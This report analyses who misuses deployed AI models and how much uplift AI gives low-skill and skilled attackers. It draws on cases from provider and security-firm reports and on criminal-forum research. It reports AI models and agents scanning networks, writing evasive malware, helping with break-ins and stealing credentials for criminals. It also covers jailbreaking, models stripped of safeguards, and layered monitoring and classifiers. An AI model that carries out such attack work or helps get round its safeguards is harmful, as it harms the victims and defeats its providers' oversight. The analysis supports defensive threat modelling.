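# Who misuses deployed AI models: low-skill attackers, opportunistic criminals and skilled adversaries

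## Kinds of attacker and what a threat model has to specify

Misuse of an AI model means using it in ways that break the law or the rules of the provider (the company that runs the model), or that go against the purpose of the product it is part of. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists some common forms: phishing messages, illegal instructions, deepfake stories and the abuse of software tools that have too many permissions. The people who misuse models range from bored teenagers to fraudsters to intelligence services. The provider has limited staff, and work that stops one group often does little against another, so it has to decide whose misuse to make hardest. A filter that recognises tricks copied from a public forum will frustrate a teenager but barely slow a military hacking unit, which can devise its own. An investigator who spends six weeks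 tracking that unit has no time for the scam accounts opened in the meantime.

Power companies had to plan for different kinds of attacker long before chatbots existed. The US Department of Energy sorts attackers into levels of capability so that utilities can decide how much to spend defending against each one. The levels don't name particular groups, so an analyst with secret information about a group can match it to a level without identifying it.

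### What goes into a threat model

A threat model is an explicit description of who might attack a system, what they want, what they can do and what harm would follow. For example, a man with no training in computer security wants to defraud pensioners by email. He has a free chatbot account, can work on the fraud in the evenings, and could take a few thousand dollars from each victim. Changing any of these details changes the sensible defence. If he had forty accounts, for instance, banning one would achieve little.

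Security writers break down a threat model in different ways. According to The Art of Service's *Threat Source and Event Identification*, NIST, the US standards agency, describes hostile actors by capability, intent and targeting, and separates them from accidents and equipment failures. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether models choose dangerous tools under pressure, adds the assets to protect. Its threat actor is the model itself, so a threat model doesn't require a human attacker, although the attackers discussed here are all people.

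A good threat model also states what the attacker can't do. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows an AI agent's purpose and tools but can't alter its configuration or protections. It excludes stolen model files and compromised servers. These assumptions seem reasonable for something like a shop's customer-service agent, but a defence that scores perfectly under them could still be useless against someone running their own copy of the model.

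Safeguards are everything a provider uses to prevent misuse. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the word only for technical measures. The wider sense also includes account bans and identity checks, as does the list in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, still publishes a plan from October 2024 that combines four layers of safeguards. Access controls determine which protections apply to each customer. Classifiers, which are models trained to spot harmful text, check each request and each answer as the model produces it. Slower monitoring then reviews the traffic, using a model that is cheap to run to pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Finally, staff look for jailbreaks that got through and patch them.

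A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should stop. Some people paste one in and hope it works. Others begin with a request the model refuses, then steer the conversation step by step. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* therefore recommends watching for many near-copies of a refused request.

Not everyone meets all these layers, because people reach models by different routes. Most use a chat page. Developers use a programming interface, which lets their own software send requests in bulk. Others use a coding agent, a model that writes and runs code and commands by itself over many steps. The agent depends on scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and chain steps together. Better scaffolding can make an unchanged model more capable, which is one reason why OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round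 of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. On all these routes the provider can read logs and ban accounts. It can do neither with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the parameters (the "weights") and run the model without the developer's supervision. Google warns that people who hold the weights may be able to remove the safeguards, and the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by the research institute IISD, says misuse of such models is harder to prevent and trace. Attackers can also use a paying customer's stolen account, in which case the logs identify the wrong person. An attacker who is blocked elsewhere can switch to open weights or stolen access, which criminologists call displacement.

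### Uplift depends on the comparison

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than with the other tools already available. AI companies measure it against different baselines. When OpenAI assesses whether a model helps beginners make known biological or chemical weapons, it compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline in its threshold for novel weapons.

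Suppose a new model gives attackers exactly as much help as an open-weight model that has been free for a year. Its uplift may be large compared with what was available in 2021, but it is zero compared with what an attacker could download today. Only the comparison with today's downloads shows what the provider would prevent by blocking its own model. The argument for a fixed baseline is that if every company measured itself against its rivals, each could justify its model by pointing to the others, and the total danger would rise without any model exceeding a risk threshold. Google does some of both, since it also considers what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

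*Threat Models*, a chart from the AI security company Irregular, divides uplift into gains in expertise and gains in scale. A beginner who can suddenly run an attack from start to finish has gained expertise, while a crime group that could always write a convincing email and now writes ten thousand of them has gained scale. In *Hacking with AI*, written for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Hamin and Scott (2024) draw a similar distinction between making existing skilled attackers better and adding new attackers who couldn't have managed before. They argue that the two may call for different policies. Better spies are a problem for whoever guards sensitive systems, while a crowd of new, mediocre hackers is a problem for every business that hasn't updated its software.

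### Three classes of attacker

A casual user has no special skill and misuses a model out of curiosity, spite or convenience, usually by copying what others have shared. An opportunistic criminal wants money and targets whichever victims are easiest to reach. A skilled actor is a person or group, often backed by a state, that can plan and carry out an attack on a chosen target without a model's help.

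The nearest official scheme is in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in January 2024. It has one column for highly capable states, another for lesser states, organised crime groups and companies that sell hacking to governments, and a third for opportunistic criminals, hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause) and less able hackers-for-hire. It covers only cyber attacks and leaves out casual users. This report counts everyone in the first two columns as a skilled actor, so a ransomware gang that picks its victims is a skilled actor even though it only wants money. The boundary between skilled actors and opportunistic criminals is blurry, because many competent gangs also attack whoever is easy to reach.

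The scheme is useful because it forecasts each class of attacker separately, showing differences that a single overall forecast would hide. For the two years to 2025, the NCSC expected AI to help the least skilled attackers a great deal with phishing and password theft, but not with moving between machines inside a network. It saw a realistic possibility that the most capable states would gain better malware.

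### What "skill" runs together

Words like "low-skill", "novice" and "expert" can refer to at least five different properties, and the companies' thresholds don't all use the same ones. Anthropic's threshold covers people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Google's threshold covers "low to medium resourced actors" and doesn't mention training. Whether a wealthy amateur or a penniless chemist falls under a threshold would therefore depend on which company wrote it.

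**Technical skill** lets an attacker work without a model and judge what a model produces. In a June 2023 experiment by Hamin and Scott, people with different levels of experience played hacking games using either ChatGPT or a search engine. Beginners produced working code faster with ChatGPT, but they also got faulty output that they lacked the skill to check well. Models have improved enormously since then, so the experiment is a poor guide to how large that handicap is now.

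**Money and staff** can replace skill. Underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The professional association ISACA describes ransomware services that rent out everything an attack needs to groups that want to extort victims but have no infrastructure of their own. In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* predicted that skilled criminals would concentrate on getting round models' safeguards and sell the result "as a service". Buyers of such a service would not need to jailbreak a model themselves.

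**Persistence** is easy to underrate. Suppose a jailbreak works once in 200 independent tries. An attacker who gives up after three tries has a 1.5% chance of success, while an equally skilled attacker who tries 500 times has about a 92% chance. The AI Security Institute proposes feeding the results of safeguard tests into an "uplift model", which estimates how much the obstacles deter real attackers. Making that estimate requires specifying how persistent the attackers are.

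**Intent** is independent of ability. Hamin and Scott point out that much hacking is only technical exploration. The law firm Mishcon de Reya tested the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model and found that security professionals triggered them during routine work. Intent also varies in degree. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* distinguishes between malicious users, who want to steal data or break something, abusive users, who use the agent in ways its owner never authorised, and users who merely ask for something outside the agent's job.

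**Knowledge of the target** may be the easiest advantage for an attacker to get. A former employee knows who approves the invoices, and a stalker knows the victim's habits and her dog's name.

Two invented cases show that an attacker's skill need not match their resources or their intent to do harm. In the first, a government sets up a hacking unit of thirty people, funds it for two years and assigns it a neighbouring country's foreign ministry as a target. The unit's members know the ministry's staff by name, but their technique is poor. They run old tools, paste in commands they only half understand, and rely on a chatbot to explain why their scripts keep failing. In the second, a programmer who breaks software for pleasure spends a weekend getting past a model's refusals, then tells the provider how she did it and stops there.

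A provider that looked for sophisticated requests would flag the programmer and miss the unit, whose questions read like a student's homework. The unit isn't a skilled actor by the definition above, since it may not manage the attack without help, though newspapers would call it one. It has money, staff, patience, a hostile purpose and a well-studied target, and lacks only the technical skill that a model can supply. The security firm Sophos similarly argues that AI matters most to people who have intent and opportunity but limited means. Anthropic separates some of these factors when it scores suspicious accounts from 0 to 100, with marks for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

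### Three senses of "who matters most"

Suppose a provider finds that, over a year, 50,000 casual users did about $20 of harm each, 500 fraudsters took $40,000 each, and four skilled groups cost their victims $3 million in total. One of the four also came close to shutting down a regional power company, which would have cost $2 billion. Casual users are the most numerous, fraudsters did the most total harm ($20 million, against $1 million for casual users), and the skilled groups could have caused the worst single event. People who agree on all these facts could still disagree about which group matters most.

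Many disputes about attackers follow this pattern. OpenAI uses the worst-event sense when it counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The 500 fraudsters never meet that threshold, however many years they continue. Hamin and Scott, who worry about a surge of somewhat competent hackers, are adding up harm across thousands of ordinary victims. Evidence for one sense can mislead when it is used for another. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic introduced the cases in its September 2026 threat-intelligence report (a published account, by a provider or security firm, of attackers it has observed) as notable rather than typical misuse. These cases can show what an attacker is able to do, but not what most attackers are like. Incident databases, which are public lists of AI harms and attacks compiled mostly from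 news and published reports, seem better suited to counting, provided the incidents reach the news.

A class of attacker can be a threat in more than one sense. In biology, the leading developers worry about beginners because of the worst single event they could cause. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that these developers have converged on a threshold of "non-expert uplift", which is met when a model meaningfully cuts the expertise, resources or time that low-skill people need to create a biological threat. Few people have ever been able to create one, so each additional person who can matters. Comparing a rare disaster with steady small losses requires an estimate of expected harm, roughly probability times size, and nobody knows the probability of the rare disaster well.

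People who agree on all these terms still disagree about which attackers to defend against. One view is that AI has closed the gap between amateurs and experts, so providers should build their defences around people who posed little threat a few years ago. Anthropic's September report supports this view. According to CyberScoop's account of it, AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers once held over lone criminals. Sceptics answer that AI has changed little for low-skill criminals. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers them some support. It argues that AI makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper without changing what they look like, and that mid-tier groups gain the most. Others would build defences around the most damaging attackers, however rare they are. They have some support from the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand,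 Britain and the United States, which said in June 2026 that the most advanced AI-enabled operations will probably stay with highly capable states, even as the barriers fall for everyone else, according to Mishcon de Reya's summary, *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026).

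## The view that AI has closed the gap between amateurs and experts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat-intelligence report, states this view bluntly in a heading: "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Anthropic writes that a hacktivist, several criminals and a state spy each ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Investigators used to take a polished operation as a sign that a government was behind it. Anthropic thinks they no longer can, because criminals and states now differ mainly in their aims.

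Google's threat-intelligence group made a more moderate claim in May. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described AI coding tools as "expert-level force multipliers" for people hunting software flaws and said they lower the barrier to developing attacks. The title of SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) is stronger, but the wording is the news site's own. The article itself says that AI lets attackers work at a scale more typical of large, well-funded groups.

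The argument behind these statements is that models can now passably do each kind of skilled work a serious break-in requires, which includes finding a way in, writing or adapting tools, working out how an unfamiliar network fits together, and sorting through the stolen data. Free attack software runs these steps in order, so the attacker doesn't even need to know which comes next. On this view, an attacker needs only a target and a willingness to commit the crime, and far more people have those than have the training. If this is right, providers should worry most about people they could once ignore. Their safeguards should also be unusually effective against these people, because a refusal that only delays an expert would stop a beginner completely.

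### The cases from August 2025 to September 2026

The first cases come from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). One criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to extort money from organisations in government, healthcare, emergency services and religion, apparently at least 17 of them in a month. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access points for weak ones, helped with the break-ins as they happened and disguised malware as Microsoft software. It then sorted the stolen files and used the victims' financial records to work out what each could pay. The criminal threatened to publish the files, rather than encrypting them as ransomware does, and demanded between $75,000 and more than $500,000.

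In the same report, Anthropic described a seller in Britain who had been advertising ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The basic program cost $400, and the most expensive item, a tool for hiding malware from antivirus software, cost $1,200. Claude helped write the encryption and the parts that evade security software. Anthropic judged that the seller probably couldn't have written either without help.

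That report also describes North Korean remote workers who used Claude in place of training. They take programming jobs at Western technology companies under false identities and send their wages home. The regime used to put such workers through years of specialised study. The ones Anthropic observed seemed unable to write basic code, fix routine bugs or compose a professional email without Claude, yet they passed technical interviews and kept their jobs.

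AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a campaign that ran from 11 January to 18 February 2026. A Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries. These firewalls guard the edge of an organisation's network. The attackers used at least two commercial AI services to write their tools and plan each stage. Once, they gave a model the complete internal map of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked how to reach the machines they couldn't get into. In several organisations they copied the entire database of login credentials. They also targeted backup servers, as criminals often do before installing ransomware.

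In May the Finnish security firm WithSecure described GREYVIBE, a Russian-speaking group that had been spying on Ukrainians since at least August 2025. The group sent emails posing as Ukrainian public bodies and built fake adult-club websites that put spyware on the phones and computers of visitors, including soldiers. It apparently used ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and an image generator at most stages of its attacks, from making pictures for the fake sites to writing the commands it ran on infected machines. WithSecure rates the group's sophistication as low to moderate. In a press statement, WithSecure researcher Mohammad Kazem Hassan Nejad called the group "a preview of how lower-sophistication actors will increasingly operate".

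The same month, Google reported the first zero-day exploit it believes an attacker developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. Criminals had planned to use the exploit on a mass scale against a popular web-based tool for administering computers. The exploit let anyone with a valid password skip the second login step. Google warned the tool's maker, and the warning may have prevented the attack.

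SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a case from Google's next report, published in September. An attacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled a team of AI agents using a coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions. The agents compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours. CyberInsider (2026) reported that they also dealt with errors as they arose.

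Anthropic's September report describes the most ambitious operations. It links several to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data in bulk and demanding payment not to release it. One suspected affiliate, a French speaker, used ten cloud servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate networks, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

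The hacktivist in the report, also a French speaker and apparently working alone, targeted European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14. Claude helped develop and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The hacktivist also built a search engine where people linked to a political movement could be looked up by name, and filled it with tens of millions of rows of data, including health identifiers.

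The students belonged to a Chinese-speaking group that used AI agents to look for flaws in security products around the clock. In one month, one set of agents found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations. It took student data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

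### Whether the operators lacked skill

Anthropic's heading is broader than the sentence under it, where Anthropic writes that AI has collapsed "the labor and tooling gap" between states and individuals. Closing a gap in labour lets individuals work at a larger scale, but they needn't gain any expertise. The 34-hour token theft is good evidence about labour, but it doesn't show whether the thief could have stolen a single token by hand.

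AWS has the best evidence of an operator who lacked skill. The operator left their plans and notes unencrypted on a server that anyone could read, so their ability doesn't have to be inferred from the results of the attack. The notes record repeated failures. The operator could run standard tools and follow a model's instructions, but couldn't compile a custom exploit, repair one that failed, or think of another approach when the plan didn't fit the network. AWS rates the operator's own ability as low to medium.

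Anthropic's judgement of the ransomware seller is less certain, because someone who leaves all the work to a model may still be able to do it themselves. The August 2025 report also describes a Russian-speaking malware writer who knew the inner workings of Windows well but still relied heavily on Claude to write the code. The evidence on the North Korean workers is stronger, since a trained programmer has little reason to need step-by-step help with the simplest parts of a web page.

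WithSecure gives three grounds for calling GREYVIBE unsophisticated. One is that the group relies heavily on language models, which makes the rating partly circular as evidence that models make up for a lack of sophistication. The other two, repeated lapses in the group's own security and the general quality of its methods, are sounder. WithSecure also thinks, with low to moderate confidence, that the group includes current or former cybercriminals, who would hardly be beginners even if they were poor spies.

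In several other cases, the published facts suggest the attackers were experienced. The extortionist of August 2025 gave Claude Code a file of preferred methods. Anthropic fairly stresses that Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions, but a newcomer doesn't have preferred methods. Google describes the people behind the zero-day as "prominent cyber crime threat actors", and Anthropic calls several of the opportunists in its ShinyHunters section "advanced threat actors". One of them claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies they were extorting. If that is true, the attacker had found flaws that companies considered worth paying for, though a model may have helped find those too.

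The students were junior professionals rather than amateurs. The two whom Anthropic identified as undergraduates attended a school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking.

The hacktivist's prior skill is the hardest to judge. Anthropic says that AI is turning "low-level" hacktivists into serious threats, and describes at length what this one built, but doesn't say what they could do beforehand. It is striking that one person built all of it, but many expert programmers also work alone.

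Google's six-hour case has a different problem, because press accounts differ on who did it. SecurityWeek names TeamPCP, a criminal group that writes its own malware and has poisoned widely used open-source packages. SiliconANGLE also covers TeamPCP but attributes the six-hour theft only to an unnamed attacker suspected of seeking profit. The attackers were experts if SecurityWeek is right, but otherwise their skill can't be determined from the public accounts.

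All these doubts stem from how the cases reached the public. Anthropic itself says its September cases "aren't typical misuse". Suppose 10,000 beginners tried to break into a company with a model's help last year and ten succeeded. A report of notable cases might describe all ten and none of the 9,990 failures, and its readers would conclude that beginners now succeed. The report would look the same if 5,000 had succeeded and the AI company had picked out ten. Anthropic's separate study of 832 banned accounts covers a much larger group.

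### How strong the victims' defences were

AWS found no sign that the firewall operator had exploited any flaw in the FortiGate software. The devices had login pages open to the internet, weak or reused passwords and no second login step. When the operator met patched software or closed ports, the attack mostly failed and they moved on to easier targets. In their notes on one victim, they described its most important systems as "well-protected". This is encouraging for defenders, because ordinary maintenance was mostly enough to stop an attacker using two AI services.

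Most of the other break-ins began in similar ways. The ShinyHunters affiliates usually started with stolen or carelessly exposed credentials. When the student group broke into networks by hand, it often got in through weak passwords and exposed control panels. GREYVIBE exploited people more than networks, tricking individuals into installing malware, which better software can only partly prevent. Anthropic acknowledges that none of the September operations it reported depended on an entirely new technique.

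Newly found flaws are the exceptions, because victims can't install a fix that doesn't exist. The students confirmed several in a major security product by testing copies in their own lab. The hacktivist used the WordPress flaw on at least four sites. The exploit that Google found would have worked even against organisations that had turned on a second login step, provided the attacker already had a password. In these cases AI seems to have given attackers more than faster access to neglected systems. But the students had training, the criminals behind the exploit Google found were prominent, and nobody has published the hacktivist's background. None of the break-ins described here clearly involved both an unskilled operator and a well-defended victim.

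People who hold the amateur-to-expert view can reply that poorly defended organisations are common, as the 600 firewalls show, and that a beginner who can get into most of them is a serious threat even if banks and defence ministries keep the beginner out. They are right about the harm, but the original claim was about skill, and being able to exploit weak targets in 55 countries is different from having an expert's skill. The defence is different too. Device owners can largely protect themselves by closing exposed logins and adding a second login step, without any help from an AI provider.

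### Which attacks would have failed without AI

Trying common passwords on a login page doesn't require a language model, and the firewall operator did much of the rest with free tools that professional testers also use. Without AI, they could probably still have broken into some of the 600 devices. It's less clear that they could have written the programs that decoded the stolen settings, or found their way around so many unfamiliar networks. AWS thinks a campaign of this size would previously have taken a much larger and more skilled team, which seems plausible for the campaign as a whole but less so for any single break-in.

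Anthropic's estimate of the difference AI made in the extortion of 17 victims is modest. It writes that such attacks would be "more difficult and time-consuming" for one person to do manually, but doesn't call them impossible. ShinyHunters was known for large thefts of this kind, and Anthropic says that criminals were scouring the internet for exposed systems long before AI. It claims that AI has made the same crimes bigger and more severe.

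The ransomware seller may be the clearest case of someone who could do nothing without a model. This large uplift to the seller may not have caused an equally large increase in harm, because the customers may have gained almost nothing. Other criminals already rent out ransomware, so a buyer who couldn't get this seller's kit for $400 could have looked elsewhere. Anthropic's account includes the seller's advertisements and prices but no buyers or victims.

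GREYVIBE's use of AI had a drawback, because WithSecure found design flaws in one of the group's malware programs, which it thinks a model helped to write, and used them to watch the group's activity for months. An expert might have caught those flaws. The group also had alternatives to AI, since a basic version of another of its programs turned up in apparently unrelated criminal campaigns. WithSecure still concludes that AI has probably let the group make up for gaps in its ability and develop its tools faster.

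The model's part in the zero-day is hard to establish. Google has high confidence that a model helped both to find the flaw and to turn it into a working attack. The script was full of textbook-style explanatory notes and gave the flaw a made-up but official-looking severity score. Those details are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. As further evidence that a model found it, Google notes that the flaw was a mistaken assumption of trust in the program's logic, which conventional scanners tend to miss and the best language models are good at noticing. A talented human could also have noticed it.

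Anthropic tries to measure uplift in each case by the speed, scale and depth of the attack. It has no comparison group of similar criminals who attempted the same thing without Claude, so every claim about what would have happened otherwise is an analyst's estimate. Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because in several of the most serious cases a person directed every step. In the September cases, people still mostly picked the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

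AI may help amateurs more over time. In January and February 2026 the firewall operator got stuck whenever a plan failed, because they couldn't repair it. A few months later, the agents in Google's six-hour case were fixing their own errors. They were only running scans and collecting credentials, which is much easier than defeating a well-maintained network, but they could do the kind of repair that the firewall operator couldn't. The Claude models in Anthropic's cyber cases also weren't its most capable, as it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. In September Google said it hadn't yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used on real targets, according to SiliconANGLE. By 16 November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which announced its next report, included the heading "The era of autonomous attacks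 has arrived".

### What would settle the question

Better evidence about the operators would help most. It has to come from outside the attack, because an impressive attack by an unknown person is equally consistent with a beginner using a good model and an expert working quickly. AWS had an operator's private notes. Police could learn as much from a seized computer or an interview after an arrest, which could show what the person had managed before they had a model and what they had tried that didn't work.

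Providers could also publish data on failed attacks. Their logs include people who asked for help with a break-in and didn't succeed, who are missing from nearly every public case. Providers could count the accounts whose users seemed inexperienced, then report what share got into a real network and what share of those networks had basic protections. These figures would be more useful than another ten case studies. Providers often can't see whether an attack worked, so they would need help from victims and security firms.

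Account bans, such as Anthropic's bans of the ShinyHunters affiliates and the student group, are another way to test what a model contributed to a criminal's attacks. If the attacks stop on the day of the ban and never resume, the model was probably supplying something the criminal lacked, but if they continue at a slower pace, it was mostly saving labour. Attacks can also continue because the criminal has switched to another company's model.

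An experiment could separate skill from labour more clearly. Researchers would build two copies of a company network, one neglected, the other patched and protected by a second login step. They would ask beginners with a model, beginners without one, and professionals without one to attack both. If the beginners with a model matched the professionals on the neglected network but failed on the patched one, that would mean AI had enabled amateurs to break into badly defended organisations but left the experts' advantage intact elsewhere. Anthropic's heading would be right as it stands only if the beginners with a model also matched the professionals on the patched network.

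## The view that AI has changed little for low-skill criminals

Published cases leave out nearly everyone who tried to use AI for a crime and failed. Some of those people complain about it on criminal forums, where members also trade tools and ask for help. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, read thousands of these conversations and concluded that, by the end of 2025, AI had helped beginners very little and people who could already program slightly more, mainly by reducing the time they spent on routine work.

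These sceptics accept that criminals use AI, but argue that they mostly use it for crimes they were already committing, and that a lack of programming skill wasn't what kept beginners from making money. If they are right, a provider that redesigns its safeguards around amateurs made dangerous by AI is preparing for a threat that has mostly not appeared.

### How the researchers read the forums

The researchers used CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million forum posts from over 15 years. Some of the forums cover cybercrime in general, and others focus on one activity, such as stealing accounts, cheating at video games or running romance scams. The researchers searched for words like "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "vibe coding", which means asking a chatbot for code in plain language and paying little attention to how the result works. They found 808,526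 threads up to 10 December 2025 with at least one matching post, and kept the 97,895 that began in or after November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since the search words also included "model", many of these threads probably have little to do with AI.

The researchers then used topic modelling software, which groups threads with similar content, and it produced 122 topics. Eleven were about AI, and none of these drew more than 100 threads in any month. These counts are too low, because the software assigned no topic to 43.7% of the threads on six boards devoted to AI. They are more useful for showing when members lost interest in one subject and took up another.

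Most of the paper's conclusions are based on researchers reading forum discussions. Two of them read 3,203 threads. They had chosen 300 at random across dates and forums and another 300 at random across topics, and a small language model run on their own computers had picked out the other 2,603 as relevant to vibe coding. One of the two then read more than 20,000 further discussions. The paper has passed peer review, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*.

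The researchers also had the model label each thread, for example as one where AI had helped somebody overcome an obstacle. About 80% of the threads it picked out were relevant. The labels were nearly always wrong, but the researchers discarded them and kept only the selection. A more serious worry is that the model chose four-fifths of the sample and favoured long, detailed threads about coding. That bias should have made successful users of AI easier to find, but the readers still found few.

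The researchers also seem to have read enough threads that they would probably have noticed beginners reporting success. If one thread in 1,000 described a beginner's success, a random sample of 600 would include none of them about 55% of the time, but someone who read another 20,000 should find roughly 20.

### What forum members used AI for

Members were most excited about "Dark AI", meaning chatbots that sellers advertise as free of safeguards and often as retrained on criminal material. They asked for free access and speculated at length about how such tools would change hacking. Those who had tried one mostly said its code didn't work unless an expert fixed it. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of beginners successfully using these chatbots to learn or to build anything. People who said they had made one of the most publicised chatbots complained about the media attention,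 because their product was only an unrestricted ChatGPT that anyone could have imitated with a well-known jailbreak.

Interest in Dark AI fell after early 2024, and members turned to jailbreaking ordinary chatbots. By the end of that year they were frustrated with that too, because new jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some members moved to open-weight models, where an old jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model, but found them slower and much less capable. Although Hughes and colleagues are severe critics of the AI industry, they call this compelling evidence that safeguards hold beginners back. The finding is less certain to hold in the future, since it depends partly on open-weight models remaining less capable.

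The members who got useful code from a chatbot could usually program already. They asked it about things they would once have looked up, such as error messages and syntax, often for their day jobs or hobbies rather than for crime. Several warned that someone who doesn't know roughly how code works can't tell which part the model got wrong. When one member posted a tutorial on using the Chinese model DeepSeek to hide malware from antivirus software, another replied that a security analyst could deal with work like this in an hour. The researchers saw no credible account of a model finding a new flaw or making malware meaningfully better.

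AI was much more useful in trades that involve little hacking. People who fill websites with junk articles for advertising money used it to produce more of them. Operators of social media bots used it to make their accounts look less automated. Others sold AI-written e-books, typically earning a few hundred dollars a week at most. Romance scammers generated messages and pictures, and one forum member claimed to answer victims in a cloned voice in real time. In 2023 a seller offered to turn photographs of any woman into fake nudes for $1 each, or $75 for 90.

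Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the price of sexualised images of real people as a measure of how well safeguards work. People pay for these images only while ordinary chatbots refuse to make them, as most did before X's Grok began producing them in early 2026.

Even in these trades, members did much of the work by hand, and many found their income shrinking. Google's AI summaries were taking visitors away from the junk websites. Romance scammers complained that potential victims were talking to companion chatbots instead. When one member proposed making money from an AI-generated influencer, another bet that 4,995 out of 5,000 imitators would fail. Hughes and colleagues call this saturation, meaning that automation lets everyone produce more of something until hardly anyone can earn much from it.

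These findings are good evidence that forum beginners hadn't become competent hackers, but they don't show that AI has changed little for low-skill criminals in general. Selling fake nudes for a dollar also takes little skill, and AI makes the trade possible at that price. The researchers think this kind of harassment is a more urgent problem than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime.

### Why coding wasn't the main obstacle

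Hughes and colleagues use the history of hacking to explain the beginners' lack of progress. In the 1980s, hackers had to build their own tools. In the 1990s, established hackers began to share theirs with younger ones, known as "skids", who could run a program without understanding it. Toolmakers later noticed that their customers needed constant help, and that running the tools for them paid better. By the time ChatGPT appeared, a beginner could rent an attack or download a working script for free.

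Chatbots compete with finished products that beginners can download. A new program from a model may not run, and a beginner can't repair it, whereas hundreds of others have already debugged a popular script. It makes sense that downloading scripts remained more popular.

Beginners mostly struggle with the business side of crime, such as keeping servers running, finding customers, avoiding account bans and turning stolen money into money they can spend. For example, a teenager with a rented phishing kit and 300 stolen card numbers may have no idea how to cash them out. A better kit that got him 3,000 card numbers would not solve that problem. Hughes and colleagues describe this using a model from earlier research, in which a new criminal technique first has to overcome barriers to entry and later meets bottlenecks when its users try to expand. AI help with coding lowers an entry barrier that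 was already low and does little about the bottlenecks.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), a study of the large dark-web forum Dread, gives this view some support. It covers 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud communities up to January 2026, and arranges the communities in six stages, from acquiring hacking tools to laundering the proceeds. Generative AI had saturated the communities where people share knowledge, but was largely absent from those for forging identities, exploiting banks and laundering money. This is roughly what we would expect if AI helps with the parts of fraud that were already easy. Forum posts are weaker evidence of what people do, however, since a launderer can use a chatbot every day without posting about it. The paper also describes the adoption of AI as rapid, which fits less well with the view that little has changed.

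In *Beyond the Hype*, an August 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue that criminals usually innovate when they lose a source of income, rather than when a new technology becomes available. On their account, the security marketers who predict many new AI-equipped criminals have misunderstood what drives criminals.

Hughes and colleagues add a social explanation, that newcomers go to forums for company and status as well as instruction, and a chatbot tutor offers no company or status. Much of the talk about Dark AI looked to the researchers like a shared hobby, similar to installing hacking software and never using it. The explanation is plausible for people who join forums. But people content to learn alone from a chatbot have less reason to join a forum, so the researchers may have studied the beginners least likely to learn that way.

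The argument about ready-made tools is also stronger for mass fraud, where thousands of people use the same kit against similar victims, than for attacks where someone has to navigate an unfamiliar company network. Skill was still in short supply for those attacks. The FortiGate operator, for instance, had free attack tools but still relied heavily on AI.

### "Stand-alone complex" and "vibercrime"

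The paper's title refers to two scenarios, which describe the most and the least that AI might change cybercrime. In a "stand-alone complex", a term from the science-fiction series *Ghost in the Shell*, AI agents take over most of the jobs that criminals now hire each other to do. One person could buy a "crime gang in a box" and leave it running for income. Some people would still work in the industry, but it would change as much as it did when criminals began renting out their tools.

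"Vibercrime" is a smaller change. Skilled criminals get somewhat more done with coding assistants, although they spend part of the time they save checking the output. Beginners find it easier to start and flood the market with fragile products they don't understand. A criminal business needs fewer staff but sells the same things to the same customers.

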